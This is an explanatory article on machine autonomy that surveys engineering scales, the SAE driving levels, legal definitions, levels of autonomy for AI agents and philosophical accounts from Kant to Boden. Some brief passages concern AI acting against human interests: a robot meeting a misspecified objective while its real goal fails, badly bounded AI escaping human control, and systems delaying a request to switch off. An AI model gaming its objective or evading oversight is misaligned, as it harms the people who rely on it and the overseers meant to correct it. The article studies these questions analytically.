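# Machine autonomy and whether autonomous systems can act against human interests

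## What is an autonomous machine?

An autonomous machine is one that can carry out a task without a person controlling it from moment to moment. Engineers apply the word to robot vacuum cleaners, aircraft autopilots, driverless cars, certain weapons and, more recently, AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Philosophers use the word more strictly, to describe a being that governs itself by its own goals or principles.

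The word "autonomous" comes from the Greek *autós*, self, and *nómos*, law. *Autonomy*, a short guide that law researchers at the University of Queensland published in 2020, defines an autonomous entity in the philosophical sense as one that establishes its own rules of conduct and follows them. Even people sometimes fall short of this high standard. For example, illness, poverty or pressure from others can undermine a patient's ability to decide about her own treatment.

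The words *autonomous* and *automatic* share their first half. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, connects the second half of *automatic* with movement. An automaton, such as a coffee machine, moves by itself, but in a way that someone else has set. An autonomous being, strictly speaking, sets the rules it acts on.

### Automatic and autonomous

Engineers distinguish autonomy from automation. According to *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016), automation means executing a process by a fixed set of rules with little or no human interaction, while an autonomous system reaches a given goal without outside input and stays within certain laws or limits. For example, an autonomous tractor can till a field and keep out of the ditches without anyone specifying the path around each ditch beforehand. A person still gives it the goal of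 tilling the field.

The thermostat is the standard hard case for definitions of autonomy. It compares a room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off, for years, without supervision. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) nevertheless classes it as automated, not autonomous, because an explicit controller makes its decisions for a fixed set of goals. Under the paper's definition, an autonomous agent achieves several coordinated goals by its own means and adapts as its environment changes.

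A thermostat does slightly better under the test in *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017), though it barely passes. Under this test, a machine is autonomous if its course of action is determined while it runs, by conditions in its environment and without human intervention. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no human help while it runs, but it would be odd to call it autonomous, since the programmer settled every step when writing the code. The paper compares it with a trading program that buys shares in whichever company scores best on certain criteria. What this program buys depends on data that arrive while it is running. If two companies tie, a version that breaks the tie itself, perhaps with a random number, is more autonomous than one that asks its user to choose.

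Others emphasize surprise. Danks (2017), in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, holds that autonomous systems make substantive decisions and plans of their own and so can act differently than people expect. His example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which won a game against the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that no human player would have made. However, surprise is an unreliable sign of autonomy, because a machine can surprise everyone who built it without having any purposes beyond the ones they gave it. Johnson and Verdicchio trace surprise to missing information. If the trading program draws its random number from the computer's clock, even its designer cannot say which company it will buy, but nobody would think it had plans. Similarly, an owner who has stopped watching a robot that waters all the gardens in the street cannot say which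 garden it is in.

The boundary between "automatic" and "autonomous" is still disputed. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) predicts that scholars will keep debating it, and notes that all machines are automatic in one sense. Spiegel also regards the boundary as fluid, because learning algorithms run far more independently of their programmers than a coffee machine does. In practice, it is usually more informative to ask what a machine does without help than which word applies to it.

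### Independent of whom, at what, and for how long

A puppet has no independence, since a puppeteer produces each of its movements. A wind-up mouse has a little. Once a child lets go, it runs across the floor by itself until the spring gives out, though it cannot steer around a chair leg. A thermostat runs much longer and responds to its surroundings, but only to temperature.

A remotely piloted military drone is far more sophisticated than any of these, but for most of its work it is closer to the puppet. Its operators watch through live video and fly it directly during every critical phase of the mission. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, has published a description of such a drone as "little more than a super-fancy remote-controlled plane". But if the radio link fails, the drone circles or heads back to base by itself until the link returns.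 A driverless car is more autonomous still. The passenger names a destination, and the car's software selects the lane, the speed and when to brake, in traffic that no programmer foresaw.

These examples show that a more complex machine is not always more autonomous. The drone is dependent even though it is more complicated than the mouse, which is briefly independent. To describe a machine's autonomy precisely, one has to specify a task, a controller and a period of time.

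A machine can be autonomous in some tasks but not others. A simple autopilot holds an aircraft's course and altitude, a better one plots a route around obstacles, and some systems can land the plane. People still load, refuel and repair it. The University of Queensland guide concludes that there is no clear point at which the aircraft becomes autonomous, and that calling it autonomous is shorthand for saying that it performs certain critical functions alone. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) applies the same idea to the robot vacuum cleaner. Its autonomy lies in replacing a person's directions about when and where to vacuum, not in the vacuuming, which any vacuum cleaner does.

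Autonomy is also always autonomy *from* somebody or something. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, treat it as a relation in which an agent is autonomous from its environment or from other agents with respect to some resource it needs and some goal it has, and otherwise depends on them. *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy* (2016) observes that a highly automated weapon looks autonomous to the enemy, who cannot control it, but merely automatic to its operator, who can. If the operator is locked out, the weapon may become autonomous for him too, although its program has not changed. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines autonomy solely by this relation and counts an agent as autonomous only when nobody retains authority over its behaviour, wherever its goals came from. By that standard, even a driverless car that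 drives well is not autonomous if its owner can order it home.

Machines also vary in how long they run on their own, from seconds for the mouse to a journey for the car. Roboticists often include duration in the definition of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) quotes one definition that requires a machine to work for a "protracted period" without an operator. Nearly every machine eventually needs someone to charge it, repair it or check what it has done. *Robots and humans as co-workers?* (2015) cites a definition under which human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level.

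Even with all three fixed, "more autonomous" can mean several things. The University of Queensland guide offers two measures for an aircraft: how often the pilot has to intervene, and how detailed the pilot's instructions have to be. "Fly from Melbourne to Brisbane" leaves far more to the machine than a list of coordinates, altitudes and air speeds. For AI agents, the freedom people allow a system also differs from what it can do with that freedom. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy by how far designers intend an agent to run without its user's involvement. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) instead measures how complex a task an agent can reliably finish without human help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the two can differ widely, since a system may have broad permissions but perform poorly on long tasks, or be highly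 capable but work under close supervision.

### Two senses of the word

These measures all concern how much a machine does by itself, not whether it has any say in its purpose. Haselager (2005), in *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, traces the split between robotics and philosophy to this distinction. Roboticists use "autonomy" to mean performing tasks independently, while philosophers use it to mean the capacity to choose one's own goals, so the two groups cannot straightforwardly debate whether machines are autonomous.

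Autonomy can mean *operational independence*, the ability to carry out a task without moment-by-moment human control, or *self-government*, the ability to set, judge and revise one's own goals or principles. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) draws a similar distinction between "executive" and "motivational" autonomy.

An agent can be self-governing without being operationally independent, and vice versa. A hospital patient who cannot eat or turn over without a nurse has lost most of her operational independence but may be as self-governing as anyone. A machine might run unattended for years on a goal it cannot question.

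An *agent* is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Spiegel takes the usual formal definition from the AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent implements a function from percept sequences to actions, meaning that it selects an action for each history of sensor readings. She notes that the goals come from outside the agent. Philosophers usually also require an agent to have intentions that it has deliberated about, but the engineering term implies neither such intentions nor consciousness. Dennett (2018), in *Autonomy, Language, and Consciousness*, found a simple kind of autonomy in bacteria, oak trees and ants, and thought that it required sensitivity to the surroundings but nothing like consciousness, "unless we want to call automatic elevators conscious".

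A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. For a chess program, capturing the queen is a means and winning is the final goal. The distinction matters because many machines already generate intermediate aims. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, imagine a household robot whose user keeps forgetting his door key. The robot records this in his profile and, unprompted, starts memory games with him. Their scheme has six steps, from the hand axe to total autonomy. This robot reaches the fifth, "technical semi-autonomy", in which a machine sets some of its own aims while people monitor it. They consider the sixth step science fiction, though not inconceivable. The robot came up with the memory games itself, but it did not come up with the purpose of helping its user and cannot drop that purpose.

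The *specified objective* is the goal, cost function or reward that designers give a machine. A cost function scores outcomes so that lower is better, while a reward is a score the machine is trained to increase. The specified objective may differ from what the designers want. Suppose the owner of the garden robot wants healthy roses, but its designers specify a certain moisture reading at a sensor. If the sensor sits in a damp corner, the robot can meet its specified objective while the roses die.

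Engineers usually treat a machine's goal as fixed. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig notes that the usual notion of an autonomous agent assumes a set goal or "utility function" (a numerical score for judging its actions), and that this notion looks oddly weak to a philosopher. In the philosophical sense, an agent with a predetermined and unchangeable goal is not autonomous.

### Programmed, but not steered

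A programmed machine only does what its program makes it do, but this doesn't rule out autonomy in either sense, because causing something is different from controlling it. Dennett (2019) drew this distinction in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* by comparing ballistic trajectories with remote control. Causes are at work throughout the flights of both a thrown stone and a remote-controlled plane, but the thrower can't change the stone's path after letting go, while the pilot can correct the plane's course all the way down.

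Control does not require power over every cause. Wheeler's *Autonomy* gives the example of a footballer who bends a free kick into the goal on a windy day. She controls the shot even though she has no power over the wind. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the same point when he remarked that nobody has ever taken determinism to show that thermostats do not control temperature.

A driverless car can be fully programmed and still have operational independence, which depends on whether anyone is directing the car as it drives. Its engineers decided months earlier how its software would respond to sensor readings, but none of them is steering it on the road.

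It is harder to say whether a machine can govern itself. The fact that outside causes shaped a machine does not by itself rule out self-government. If it did, people could not govern themselves either, since they did not choose their genes or their upbringing. This leaves open what else a machine would need to govern itself.

### From "autonomous" to "against us"

In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio argue that when non-experts hear that machines have autonomy, they attribute to them something close to the human freedom to behave as one chooses. The word suggests an entity with free will and interests of its own, which can easily lead them to fear that no amount of programming will control it. *Autonomy in AI Systems* (2022) blames the field's vocabulary more generally, for terms that mean something specific to technologists and something else to the public. Spiegel thinks the ambiguity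 inflates hopes as well as fears. These are scholars' interpretations, and surveys would be needed to establish whether the public reasons this way.

A machine that runs by itself does not necessarily have interests of its own. "Autonomous" can mean operationally independent or self-governing, and the following argument relies on both meanings: this machine is autonomous; autonomous beings have interests of their own and may put them ahead of ours; therefore, this machine may turn against us. The first premise is true of a driverless car if "autonomous" means operationally independent, and the second is plausible if it means self-governing, but the conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in both premises.

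Even if this defeats the argument, the worry may remain. Wheeler distinguishes the fear of a superintelligent machine whose self-generated goals diverge from ours from the fear of existing systems, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, to which people are handing over control. He suggests that the second fear is arguably more pressing, although those systems have nothing like self-government. Johnson and Verdicchio themselves accept that badly bounded AI can escape human control, and they would direct the anxiety at the people who build and deploy it. This leaves open whether a machine must choose its own goals to act against human interests, or whether it can do so by pursuing a goal someone gave it when nobody is able to stop it.

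## How do engineers and laws define machine autonomy?

Engineers and lawmakers mostly define autonomy as some form of operational independence, but they measure it differently and so can disagree about the same machine. For example, a robotaxi carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, while company staff in a distant office advise its software when it gets stuck. A supervised car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on the motorway, but its driver must keep watching the road. Several definitions count only the robotaxi as autonomous, while others count both cars or neither.

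### Who makes the decisions

One of the earliest scales of automation came from undersea robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people can remotely control vehicles that search for, handle and recover objects underwater. Their scale has ten levels, which divide decisions between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 up, the computer acts without waiting. At level 7 it always reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it makes every decision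 and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is especially important because it changes what happens when the person does nothing. If a program drafts email replies and its user falls asleep, a draft stays unsent at level 5 but goes out at level 6.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation, because a single number cannot describe a machine that does some parts of a job alone and leaves others to people. A hospital monitor might collect and analyse a patient's heart readings unaided while a doctor makes every decision about treatment. Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing it. The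 driver of the supervised car, for instance, has to monitor the steering instead of doing it.

### Independence from the operator

In the 2000s a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew up a framework called *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems*. A vehicle's rating depends on how little it needs its operator, how complex its mission is and how difficult its surroundings are. A robot that crosses a forest unaided rates higher overall than one that crosses an empty car park unaided, even though both are equally independent of their operators.

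NASA defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while "operating independently of external control". It separates autonomy from artificial intelligence, which autonomous systems may or may not use. On this definition, a spacecraft that follows simple hand-written rules is autonomous if the rules let it reach its goals without help from the ground. The US military similarly calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

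### Agendas and learning

In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996), Franklin and Graesser define autonomy without mentioning an operator. They describe an autonomous agent as part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time. It pursues "its own agenda", and its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't meet this definition, because it stops after each run and the payslips it prints do not normally affect its later input. A thermostat does, because the heating it switches on changes the temperature it measures next.

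In practice, a machine with "its own agenda" is one that keeps pursuing a goal instead of waiting for its next instruction. This does not require self-government, since someone else can set the goal, as with a thermostat's temperature. Such an agenda can include self-preservation. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* lists survival among the four main functions of any autonomous system, because a system that has stopped working cannot achieve its goals. Survival there is a means to completing the mission, and the machine need not value its own existence.

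Russell and Norvig's AI textbook ties autonomy to learning. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on knowledge its designers built in instead of on what it perceives. That knowledge may be incomplete or wrong, so a rational agent should learn what it can to correct for this. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt collects is more autonomous than one that always follows its factory route, even if neither needs its owner's help. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* places machines on a similar scale, according to how independent they are of their design and the knowledge they were given.

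By this measure, a machine could run unattended for years and have no autonomy at all.

### The SAE levels of driving automation

The best-known scheme for cars is *J3016* (2021), from SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle industries. *J3016* defines six levels of driving automation by how they divide the "dynamic driving task" between a person and a system. This task covers what a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to hazards, and signalling. It excludes choosing where and when to travel.

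| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who acts if the system fails or reaches its limits | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited conditions |
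| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

Only sustained driving counts toward a car's level, so automatic emergency braking, which lasts only a moment, leaves a car at Level 0. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0, since it holds a speed without responding to traffic. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front, is Level 1, as is a parking feature that steers while the driver works the pedals.

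At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver has to respond to anything it misses. In one of SAE International's examples, a car parks itself while its driver stands outside and holds down a button on the key fob. If a dog walks into the car's path, the driver must release the button to stop the car. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says that if you are expected to pay attention, you are still driving.

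At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway. The person can stop watching the road but must stay ready to take over. If the car comes to a crash scene it cannot handle, the system alerts the person and can keep driving for at least several seconds while they prepare. The person must also respond to an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre, without waiting for an alert.

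At Level 4 nobody has to take over. If a computer fails, or the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", which means a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder. A passenger can sleep through this. A Level 4 system may also delay a passenger's request to switch it off, and its designers may prevent passengers from taking over at all, to reduce the risk of a crash.

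A Level 5 car could do the same anywhere in its region, in any conditions a typically skilled driver could manage. It might still have to pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm.

SAE International calls the conditions for which a system is designed its *operational design domain*. They can include places, speeds, weather and times of day. One example in the standard is a vehicle designed to operate only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. The numbered levels are categories rather than a ranking, and a level is a poor guide to how advanced a system is unless the domain is also known. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that handles open roads in bad weather needs much more sophisticated technology.

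Manufacturers assign the levels according to the roles they intend for the person and the system, and no set of tests can conclusively establish a car's level. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a test driver sits behind the wheel and intervenes when necessary, and a Level 3 system is still Level 3 even if the person who should be ready to take over has fallen asleep. A supervised car could therefore drive better than a prototype robotaxi and still be Level 2.

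SAE International revised the standard in September 2026. The new edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), keeps the six levels and supplements their formal definitions with short, plainer descriptions. In these descriptions, Level 2 requires "continual driver supervision". Level 3 requires a human to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction, while at Level 4 human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk".

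### Why SAE avoided the word "autonomous"

In the 2021 edition, SAE International explains why it does not call driving systems autonomous. Researchers in robotics and AI had long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Over time it came to mean simply "automated", which obscured whether a vehicle relies on outside help. If a car depends on communication with others for important functions, SAE International considers it cooperative, not autonomous. Usage is also inconsistent. Some people use "autonomous" only for Level 5, others use it for every level, and some US state laws apply it from roughly Level 3 upwards.

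SAE International's other objection is that autonomy in law means the capacity for self-governance. It argues that even the most advanced driving systems lack this capacity because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. The point about algorithms is weak, because outside causes shape people too, but the point about obedience is stronger. A robotaxi may delay switching off when a passenger asks it to, but only because its designers provided for the delay, and it does not choose the destination or purpose of the trip.

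### What remote assistants do

The robotaxi's remote staff make it harder to say how independent the car is. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) listed new terms for remote support among the main changes. In *remote driving*, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, which does not count as driving automation. In *remote assistance*, a distant person gives the software information or advice in a situation it cannot manage, and the software keeps driving.

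Suppose a robotaxi stops because an object in its lane seems too large to drive over. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. At unexpected roadworks, an assistant might give the car a path around the site, and the car then follows it by itself.

Under the standard, this kind of help leaves the robotaxi at Level 4. If the car relied on remote staff to take over the driving after a failure, even occasionally, it would be at Level 3. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, makes a similar distinction, describing remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle (AVSC, 2023).

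The safety researcher Philip Koopman, quoted in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, concludes that the vehicle keeps full responsibility for driving safely. Frequent calls for help might make a service expensive to expand, but he does not regard them as a safety problem. He worries more about a car that needs help but fails to request it.

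However, an assistant without formal responsibility for safety can still affect it. In the example of the bag, the software has classified the object as too large to drive over, and the assistant overrules it. If the bag were full of bricks and the car crashed, the assistant's mistake would have helped cause the crash, even though the software did all the driving.

### Definitions in law

California law uses the term "autonomous", which SAE avoids. Under a law passed in 2012, the state's vehicle code defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without a human operator actively controlling or monitoring it. Features such as emergency braking, parking assistance and lane keeping do not make a car autonomous unless they can drive it without that control or monitoring. The definition therefore excludes the supervised car, whose driver must monitor it. The robotaxi qualifies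 as autonomous but still has a legal operator, who is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever engages the technology.

California's test is based on what the technology can do, whereas an SAE level is based on what its designers intend. A car that can drive unsupervised, but whose manufacturer requires the driver to watch the road, would be at Level 2 yet might meet California's definition.

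The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes autonomy in its definition of AI. Under Article 3, an AI system is machine-based, works with varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, in the act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement and some ability to work without human intervention.

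This requirement is easy to meet. A spam filter that has learned to recognize junk mail meets it, as do the robotaxi and a supervised car that uses machine learning to recognize other vehicles. The definition determines which systems count as AI, but the act does not rank them by autonomy. Its obligations depend mainly on what people use a system for.

### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* classifies AI agents by the role they leave to the user. It describes five hypothetical versions of one agent, all with the same language model and tools, handling the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

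- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and directs the research and calls on the agent for help, such as a summary of an article.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** The user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and does the research but regularly asks for the user's preferences and feedback.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent involves the user only when it cannot get past an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs permission for an important action.
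- **Level 5, observer.** The user can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other way to intervene.

Since only the user's role changes, the example illustrates the paper's main claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability.

The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. It uses "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. One that can browse the web and write code, but keeps asking its user for feedback, has more agency and less autonomy. Both matter for safety, since an unsupervised agent can do little damage if it can only do arithmetic.

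Requiring a user's approval does not necessarily make an agent much safer. The paper describes similar risks from an agent that can earn money entirely by itself and one that can do so after a user's simple approval. Users may also stop paying attention and approve whatever appears on the screen.

The paper proposes a test to determine an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user becomes more involved with each round until the agent reaches that rate. The least involvement needed determines the level. The result would reflect skill as well as design, because an agent that fails alone might lack the ability to do the tasks or might have been designed to wait for approval.

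*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* classifies an agent as delegated or autonomous according to whether anyone retains authority over it. This authority takes the form of a *mandate*, an authorization to act on someone's behalf that this person can revoke. A coding agent that completes a task for a developer is therefore delegated, however long it works alone, while a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous.

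Holding an agent's mandate differs from owning the agent. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down, and even an autonomous agent has an owner. For example, a software company might run an agent for a customer who holds the mandate. If the customer ended the agent's authority to act for her and the company left it running, the agent would become autonomous. The distinction between holder and owner helps establish who is answerable for an agent's behaviour.

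### The two cars compared

The table applies each definition to the two cars. The definitions for AI agents fit cars only by analogy.

| Definition | What it measures | Robotaxi | Supervised car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who makes decisions | Near the top, except when it asks for help | High for steering, low for dealing with hazards |
| NIST | Independence from the operator, given the task and surroundings | High | Low |
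| Franklin and Graesser | Sensing and acting over time in pursuit of an agenda | Autonomous agent | Autonomous agent |
| Russell and Norvig | Reliance on learning over built-in knowledge | Depends on what it learns | Depends on what it learns |
| SAE International | Intended roles of person and system | Level 4 | Level 2 |
| California | Ability to drive without human control or monitoring | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
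| EU AI Act | Some independence from human involvement | Some autonomy | Some autonomy |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user's role | Approver or observer | Collaborator |
| *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* | Whether anyone holds a revocable mandate | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

The robotaxi's remote assistants account for some of the differences. In ordinary traffic, the car decides what to do and when to contact them, which puts it at about level 9 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. When it stops in front of the bag and waits for permission to continue, it drops to about level 5. Its SAE level stays the same because the software does the driving in both situations. But in the older research sense that SAE International describes, a robotaxi that depends on its assistants for important functions is cooperative, not autonomous.

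The user's role depends on who counts as the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines the user as whoever makes the initial request. In a robotaxi, that is the passenger, who is mostly an observer. The assistants who step in when the car is stuck are closer to approvers.

The supervised car could even rank higher under Russell and Norvig's definition. If the robotaxi's software stays fixed between updates while the supervised car learns how sharply to brake on its owner's route to work, the supervised car would be more autonomous in that respect, even though it needs a driver and the robotaxi does not. The comparison is harder if both cars learned to drive from recorded journeys before they went on sale, because it is debatable whether that knowledge counts as built in or learned.

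These definitions don't specify whose interests a machine serves. Suppose the robotaxi company changes the specified objective so that its cars stop in cycle lanes to pick up passengers faster. The company would gain, but cyclists would have to swerve into traffic. Every entry in the table would stay the same. The car would still be at Level 4, California would still class it as autonomous, and it would need its remote assistants as much as before.

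Two of the definitions come closest to addressing whether autonomous systems can act against human interests. Franklin and Graesser require an agent to have an agenda, but the agenda can come from anyone and benefit anyone. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* requires a delegated agent to act on someone's behalf. This identifies whom the agent answers to but not how it treats everyone else, so the company could hold a valid mandate over a car that endangers cyclists.

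## What does autonomy mean in philosophy, and could a machine have it?

Philosophers reserve the word "autonomy" for agents that have more say over what they pursue than a robotaxi does. If a company changes its robotaxis' specified objective, the cars pursue the new one as readily as the old. Philosophers disagree about how much more say autonomy requires. For Immanuel Kant, an autonomous agent acts on principles that it gives itself. Many later philosophers require only that a person's motives be her own. Since the 1990s, some researchers have also defined autonomy with machines in mind, by dividing self-government into parts that a machine might have or lack.

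### Giving oneself the law

In 1785 Kant defined autonomy as "the property of the will by which it is a law to itself" (translation quoted in Pianca and Santucci, 2022, *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*). For Kant, the will is the capacity to act on principles, and a law is a principle that holds for every rational being. In one of his examples, a man who needs money considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, though he knows he cannot. He asks whether everyone could act on the same principle. If everyone did, nobody would believe such promises and they would no longer secure loans, so a rational will rejects the principle. The man doesn't need anyone to order him to be honest, because he works out what the law requires with his own reason and binds himself by it.

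Kant called the opposite of autonomy heteronomy, in which the will takes its law from something other than itself. Obeying a king out of fear is heteronomous, and so is obeying one's own appetite. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices only to keep his customers is not acting autonomously, even though nobody is forcing him to do it.

Operating without human control does not make a machine autonomous in Kant's sense. A robotaxi gives way to a cyclist because its objective penalizes collisions. If its engineers turned the penalty into a reward, it would try to hit the cyclist. To be autonomous, the car would have to understand for itself why it ought to give way. For this reason, some philosophers expect a truly autonomous machine to be moral.

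### Motives of one's own

Recent philosophical work on autonomy mostly concerns *personal autonomy*, which usually does not require moral principles. A woman who devotes her life to collecting stamps can be autonomous if that life is really hers.

In his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of what makes a motive one's own. He observed that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but does not want to act on the craving, so when he takes the drug he acts on a desire he rejects, while a willing addict is glad to have the same craving. Frankfurt called a creature a "wanton" if it has desires but does not care which of them wins, and he counted animals and very young children as wantons. A machine that pursues a reward but has no attitude toward that reward would also be a wanton.

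On one view, an agent is autonomous when it acts on the desire it wants to have. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) calls this view *procedural* because the content of the desire makes no difference. *Substantive* theories add that the agent must act from the right values, and the paper counts Kant's among them. On a procedural theory, a machine could govern itself by values that are terrible for people.

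Frankfurt's test has a gap, because a hypnotist could make the unwilling addict glad of his craving, and the addict would then pass even though his new attitude is the hypnotist's work. Prunkl addresses this case in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI* with an *authenticity* condition, which requires that a person's beliefs and values be her own and not the product of manipulative or distorting outside influences. Prunkl also sets an *agency* condition, which requires the effective capacity to make and carry out important decisions, with meaningful options to choose from. A prisoner, for example, may hold authentic values but have little chance to act on them.

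The robotaxi partly meets the agency condition, since it makes decisions and carries them out, but it has no values of its own that could be authentic or inauthentic. Prunkl concludes that what engineers call autonomy resembles the human kind only superficially, if at all, though she does not claim that machines could never have the human kind.

### Accounts built for machines

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines autonomy in three layers, using a specification language based on set theory. An *object* has attributes and actions it can perform. An agent is an object with at least one goal, and an autonomous agent is an agent that also has at least one motivation.

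Their definition of "agent" is broader than usual because an agent need not sense anything. A coffee cup becomes an agent when someone fills it, since it then serves that person's goal of storing coffee. It becomes an object again when nobody is using it. The cup gets its goal from its user, but if every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own.

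According to Luck and d'Inverno, autonomous agents generate their own goals from motivations. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, while a motivation is a desire or preference that gives rise to goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank. Their main machine example is a robot on a car production line, with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Its normal goal is to fit tyres, but it switches to recharging when its power runs low and to pausing when it is close to overheating. Because the robot generates these goals itself, they consider it autonomous. They also treat autonomy as absolute, meaning that a machine either has it or does not.

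The definition separates the robot from the cup, but it requires little self-government. The robot's designers gave it its motivations and defined "achievement" as fitting tyres, which is what the factory wanted. A robotaxi that drives off to recharge when its battery is low would arguably meet the definition too. In this framework, motivations can change in response to the environment, but the definition doesn't require the robot to be able to judge them.

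In *Autonomy and Artificiality*, Boden (1993) treats autonomy as a matter of degree. She begins with two conflicting intuitions. A creature that merely reacts to its surroundings does not seem autonomous. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, described an ant like this, whose winding path was just a series of simple reactions to the ground in front of it. But a creature that follows a plan someone else put inside it seems like a puppet. Boden reconciles these intuitions by looking at three aspects of how a creature's behaviour is controlled.

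One aspect of autonomy is how far a creature's responses depend on its past experience, rather than on its present surroundings acting on built-in mechanisms. When experience matters more, two creatures of the same design can come to behave differently, which gives each some individuality.

Another aspect of autonomy is how far the controlling mechanisms are self-generated rather than imposed from outside. Boden's examples come from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers. In a simulation of flocking, each virtual bird follows three simple rules about keeping its distance, matching its neighbours' speed and moving towards the middle of the group around it. The flock splits to pass an obstacle and re-forms on the other side, although no rule mentions a flock. In other experiments, researchers let the neural networks of simulated insect-like robots evolve. If a task did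 not require whiskers, a network could lose its links to them and use the spare units for vision. Some robots even lost the use of an eye they did not need, although nobody had designed them to.

The last aspect is how far the creature can reflect on its own mechanisms and selectively change them. Evolving programs change themselves through trial and selection, but many people consider conscious deliberation central to human autonomy. Boden thought the best models of deliberation came from older, rule-based AI, in which one level of a program could work on the processes at a lower level.

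Wheeler treats these three aspects as the axes of an "autonomy space", in which a machine's position shows how autonomous it is. He thinks self-organization is not enough to make an agent autonomous, since slime moulds and certain chemical reactions also organize themselves. Besides these three aspects, in his view, full autonomy requires the ability to form a life-plan of one's own and to change it when experience or new evidence gives reason to. Wheeler adds this requirement because he wants to know what the superintelligence that people fear would need to have.

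It is hard to say what would make a life-plan the machine's own, or whether making one requires consciousness. Wheeler suggests the easier question of whether a machine could add new values and desires to the set that governs its behaviour. He cites neuroscientific work proposing that the human brain does this through Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of a hypothesis when evidence arrives. AI researchers have used Bayesian methods for decades, so he sees no barrier in principle to machines doing the same. However, evidence that it will rain is much easier to identify than evidence for valuing honesty, so a machine that updates its beliefs perfectly might still have no way to decide what to care about.

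### A thermostat, a robotaxi and an AI agent

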